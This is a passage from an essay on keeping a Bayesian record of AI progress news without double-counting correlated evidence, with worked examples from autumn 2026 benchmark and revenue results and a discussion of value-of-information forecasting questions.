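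The people who revised their forecasts don't count as separate observations either. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, which is a different milestone. Both men were responding to METR's report, and they discussed it on Patel's podcast. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, so their forecasts may not be independent either. Each revision is further evidence only to the extent that the forecaster added judgement or private knowledge. Naam's figures add more independent information than a seventh extrapolation from Anthropic would, because they come from two other companies and from everyday work, and they point towards a later date.

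## How can a forecaster keep account of AI news without counting it twice?

A forecaster can keep a running record, multiplying their odds by a likelihood ratio for each new result, or refit the whole forecast every few months from all the evidence at once. With a running record, it is easy to count the same evidence twice, because people tend to score each result on its own. Refitting avoids this if the forecaster considers the evidence jointly, but the new forecast doesn't show which observations changed it. When Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, two of his three reasons were changes to his group's forecasting model, which readers could not have known from the two dates alone.

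A forecaster can try to measure what an observation contributed by refitting without it, but this works badly for related results. In the earlier example of ten successes from one trend, the joint likelihood ratio for short timelines was 1.99. It is still 1.99 after removing any one success, so each seems to have contributed nothing, although together they roughly doubled the odds. The forecaster has to leave out a whole group of results with a common cause, so both methods depend on grouping results sensibly.

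### Keeping the record

A record that avoids the worst errors takes six steps:

1. State the hypotheses, including the milestone and a date.
2. Before each result comes out, write down how likely it is under each hypothesis.
3. Group the results by what caused them.
4. Score each group once, taking as given everything already in the record.
5. Where someone chose what to publish, score the chance of the announcement and not just the chance of the result.
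6. Enter the results that should have appeared by now and haven't.

The second step matters because people find it hard to remember how surprised they should have been. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, posted in 2023, is an early attempt at it. For each topic, the writer recorded what they expected, what would violate that expectation, and how much they should then update. For example, before Google released its first Gemini model, the writer expected it to score within ten percentage points of GPT-4 across many benchmarks. A much better model would make them slightly more confident in short timelines, and a much worse one slightly less.

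The writer also worried that committing to an update in advance might make it harder to react properly to unforeseen details. Forecasters should be free to depart from their written numbers, as long as they record that they did so and explain why.

### Five pieces of news from autumn 2026

Suppose a forecaster starts a record at the end of September 2026 and gives a 50% probability to the short-timeline hypothesis, which is that AGI, by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, will exist by the end of 2031. The rival hypothesis is that it won't. Five pieces of news arrive over the next two months, and someone who scores the headlines one at a time might write the following. The results are real, but all the probabilities are illustrative.

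| Result | Chance if AGI comes by 2031 | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| It scores 70.3% with the standard set-up | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place on the Artificial Analysis index | 48% | 40% | 1.2 |
| No model meets Epoch AI's standard for its own staff | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |
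| US productivity grows by 2.1% in a year | 48% | 50% | 0.96 |
| OpenAI's revenue is flat for two months | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |

The six ratios multiply to 1.38, which raises the forecaster's probability from 50% to 58%. But most of the good news in the table was old.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, tests models with two kinds of software around them. The standard kind lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% depended on the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the previous model had already scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapter at the start of September. Anyone who had seen those scores should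 have been nearly certain that the next model would do about as well.

The choice of set-up also affected scores much more than the new model did. At the same level of reasoning effort, the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points, while moving to GPT-6.2 raised the best standard score by fewer than eight. About five weeks before GPT-6 Astra's scores came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in an older model. The high scores with an adapter therefore share a cause besides the models' ability.

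Selective reporting affects this entry too. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so a record should also give the date of each figure.

Gemini 4 Carbon's first place is weaker evidence still, because some model always holds first place. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it 59 points, nine more than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. But Claude Opus 5.5 already had 58, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). Eight of Google's nine points therefore only brought it level with Claude Opus 5.5, and the highest score of any model rose by one point. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate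 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows three other models ranked above Carbon three weeks later.

The other three results are better evidence about work than about tests. In November, Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The grades contain information that the index doesn't, so there is good reason to count them separately from the ARC and Artificial Analysis results.

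The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Many outlets had given $70 billion in September, but that figure included the full value of sales through partners, so a forecaster who compared it with November's would have wrongly recorded a collapse. If today's models do poorly at real work, that could explain both the flat revenue and Epoch AI's grades, so the two belong in one group. The productivity figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics goes in a separate group. It was at the low end of the past two years' range, but a single reading is weak evidence.

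### Scoring the groups

The forecaster now scores each group once. For the test scores, the forecaster estimates how likely it was, given what everyone knew in September, that a new model would beat 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and that another would lead the index. For the work group, the chain rule gives the joint ratio. After Epoch AI's result, the chance of flat revenue rises from 20% to 25% if AGI comes by 2031 and from 25% to 28% if it doesn't, so the probability of both results is 15% in the first case and 21% in the second.

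| Group | Chance if AGI comes by 2031 | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (ARC-AGI-3, Artificial Analysis) | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |
| Usefulness at work (Epoch AI, OpenAI's revenue) | 15% | 21% | 0.71 |
| Productivity | 48% | 50% | 0.96 |

The product is 0.73, which lowers the forecaster's probability from 50% to 42%. The same news raised the headline reader's probability by eight points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the test scores, whose ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.06 once the forecaster takes the September results as given.

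Another forecaster could reasonably group the news differently. OpenAI's revenue may have been flat because customers moved to Anthropic or Google, which is about equally likely on either timeline. Or the forecaster might group Epoch AI's grades with the test scores, since both concern some of the same models, and then estimate how likely the models were to do poor work given their high test scores. If AGI is five years away, good test scores should usually come with good work, so the forecaster might put that chance at 55% on the short timeline and leave it at 75% on the long one.

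| How the forecaster groups the news | Combined ratio | Probability of AGI by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, each headline scored alone | 1.38 | 58% |
| Epoch AI's grades with revenue | 0.73 | 42% |
| Revenue treated as competition between companies | 0.81 | 45% |
| Epoch AI's grades with the test scores, revenue alone | 0.60 | 37% |

The three sets of groups differ by eight points, so a forecaster who publishes "42%" from such a record is overstating its precision. But all three move the forecast in the same direction, and the ungrouped record moves it in the opposite direction. The movement limit can't be used to detect the ungrouped record's mistake. For a 50% forecast that will resolve in about five years, a typical two-month change is around nine points, so a rise of eight and a fall of eight both look normal.

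The sixth step records a missing result, which someone reading only headlines would leave out. OpenAI has its own test of professional tasks, called GDPval, but EconoTimes noted on 28 October that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. If the forecaster had given a published result a 35% chance on the short timeline and 30% on the long one, its absence has a ratio of 65/70, or 0.93, and lowers the main record from 42% to 40%. This change is small, but a year contains many such missing results, and most of them move the forecast in the same direction.

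This analysis doesn't judge the autumn's news as a whole, because the five pieces leave out METR's report on Anthropic and the October mathematics results. Both pointed towards short timelines and could easily outweigh everything in the tables.

### How to find stronger evidence

A year of carefully grouped headlines may still contain little information, so it helps to decide in advance which questions are worth following. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find these questions. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how likely each one is and how much it would change the final probability.

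The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. To rank them, the institute used a measure called value of information. If c is the event in question, then

value of information = P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecaster's new probability from the old one, which is large when the answer would change their mind a lot. Because the formula weights each answer by its chance, a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen usually has a low value. Dividing a question's value by the value of learning the final outcome gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question should resolve on average.

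The measure works just as well for timelines. For a forecaster who gives short timelines a 50% chance, the benchmark from the first section, which models had a 90% chance of passing on short timelines and 80% on long ones, should resolve 1.4% of the uncertainty. A hypothetical question about whether several large firms will hand whole departments to AI by 2028, with a 50% chance of a yes on short timelines and 10% on long ones, should resolve 15%, about ten times as much.

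Eight superforecasters rated the best of the new questions alongside ten popular ones from forecasting websites:

| Question | Average share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds ineffectively | 6.3% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% |
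| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030 (popular question) | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 (popular question) | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

These results come from eight people, and single answers had a large effect. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person the question was worth 25% of the maximum, which accounts for most of the question's high average. The ranking also concerns extinction, so it can't show which questions matter most for timelines. Of the questions near the top, the one about revenue most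 obviously bears on both. Even after the best questions were answered, more than nine tenths of the uncertainty would remain.

The study also shows that multiplying separate factors can produce an impossible probability. On average, the superforecasters said that four of the leading events would raise their risk of extinction by factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. The product is about 1,400, which would raise their average risk from 0.25% to over 350%. When the institute asked about all four events together, the answer was a factor of 10.7. The comparison is rough, because the joint question came in a later survey, when the average risk was higher, and a few extreme answers inflated the separate factors. But asking directly about the combination clearly gave a more sensible number.

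How informative a question is depends on the forecaster. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which came out of the same research programme as *Conditional Trees*, found that the most informative questions for sceptics and for worried experts were fairly different. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of harmful abilities, while the experts cared more about progress in making AI safe. The institute's second measure, value of discrimination, estimates how much an answer would be expected to change the disagreement between two people. Two timeline forecasters could use it to choose the few results they should both watch.

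The method takes a lot of work, and nobody yet knows whether people will update as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this when the questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus hosts the four leading indicators as open questions, paired with the question about extinction, so others can record their own conditional forecasts before then.

### Saying in advance what would count against a forecast

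In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this prediction testable. On the author's reading, powerful AI could automate AI research, most remote scientific work inside a given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. In late 2025, the author gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

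A miss in 2027 would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If Anthropic meant 50%, the author's 94% chance of a miss gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.94/0.5, or 1.9, in favour of the author's view. It would also come late. The author therefore worked backwards from March 2027, using a compressed version of the *AI 2027* scenario, to find out what Anthropic's view implied for the year before:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers at the company | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
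|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Those that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all the engineering | Virtually all |

The author expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row, and published a list of what each side should do in several cases, which makes it much harder to explain away a result later. If the June row came true, the author would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. If progress matched the author's expectation, Anthropic should admit that it was wrong. If progress fell between the two, the author would shorten their timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

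The list still doesn't specify whose measurement of the speed-up would settle the question. The author defined the speed-up carefully and warned that it might be hard to judge, but Anthropic's staff survey (4 times) would more than satisfy the June row, while METR's study of developers (at most 1.2 times) would fail even the March row. A good test specifies who will measure the result, as well as the number and the date. The time-horizon figure was easier to check. The trend the author was using implied that models would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and METR's measurements reached that level in April.

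### Is it a mistake to score news at all?

Many good forecasters would never keep such a record. They would say that the ratios are guesses, that multiplying them makes the result look more rigorous than it is, and that the time would be better spent thinking about how AI is likely to develop. Kwa and Chan also advise thinking about the problem directly instead of counting updates.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that comparing people's answers to a long list of conditional questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, may miss why they disagree, because they often see the world differently. The essay suggests keeping the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI will follow once AI can complete month-long tasks, and another thinks it also requires AI that learns on the job as people do. They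 will give very different ratios for the same METR result, and no list of ratios would show that they disagree about whether AGI requires learning on the job. They would discover this within minutes by trying out each other's models.

This objection is right that a forecast should come from a model of how the milestone might arrive. A forecaster can revise such a model to include a new argument or correct an old mistake, whereas a bad ratio in a record affects every later forecast. In the autumn example, the forecaster also needed a model like this to decide which results shared a cause.

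But a refit still involves guesses. Someone who refits in December has to judge how much the ARC-AGI-3 scores matter after months of headlines, and without the record they would have no note of what they expected in September. If the record stands at 42% and the refit gives 65%, the forecaster should be able to explain the gap with something specific, such as METR's report, a new argument, or an error in an old ratio. If they can't, they have probably counted some of the news twice.
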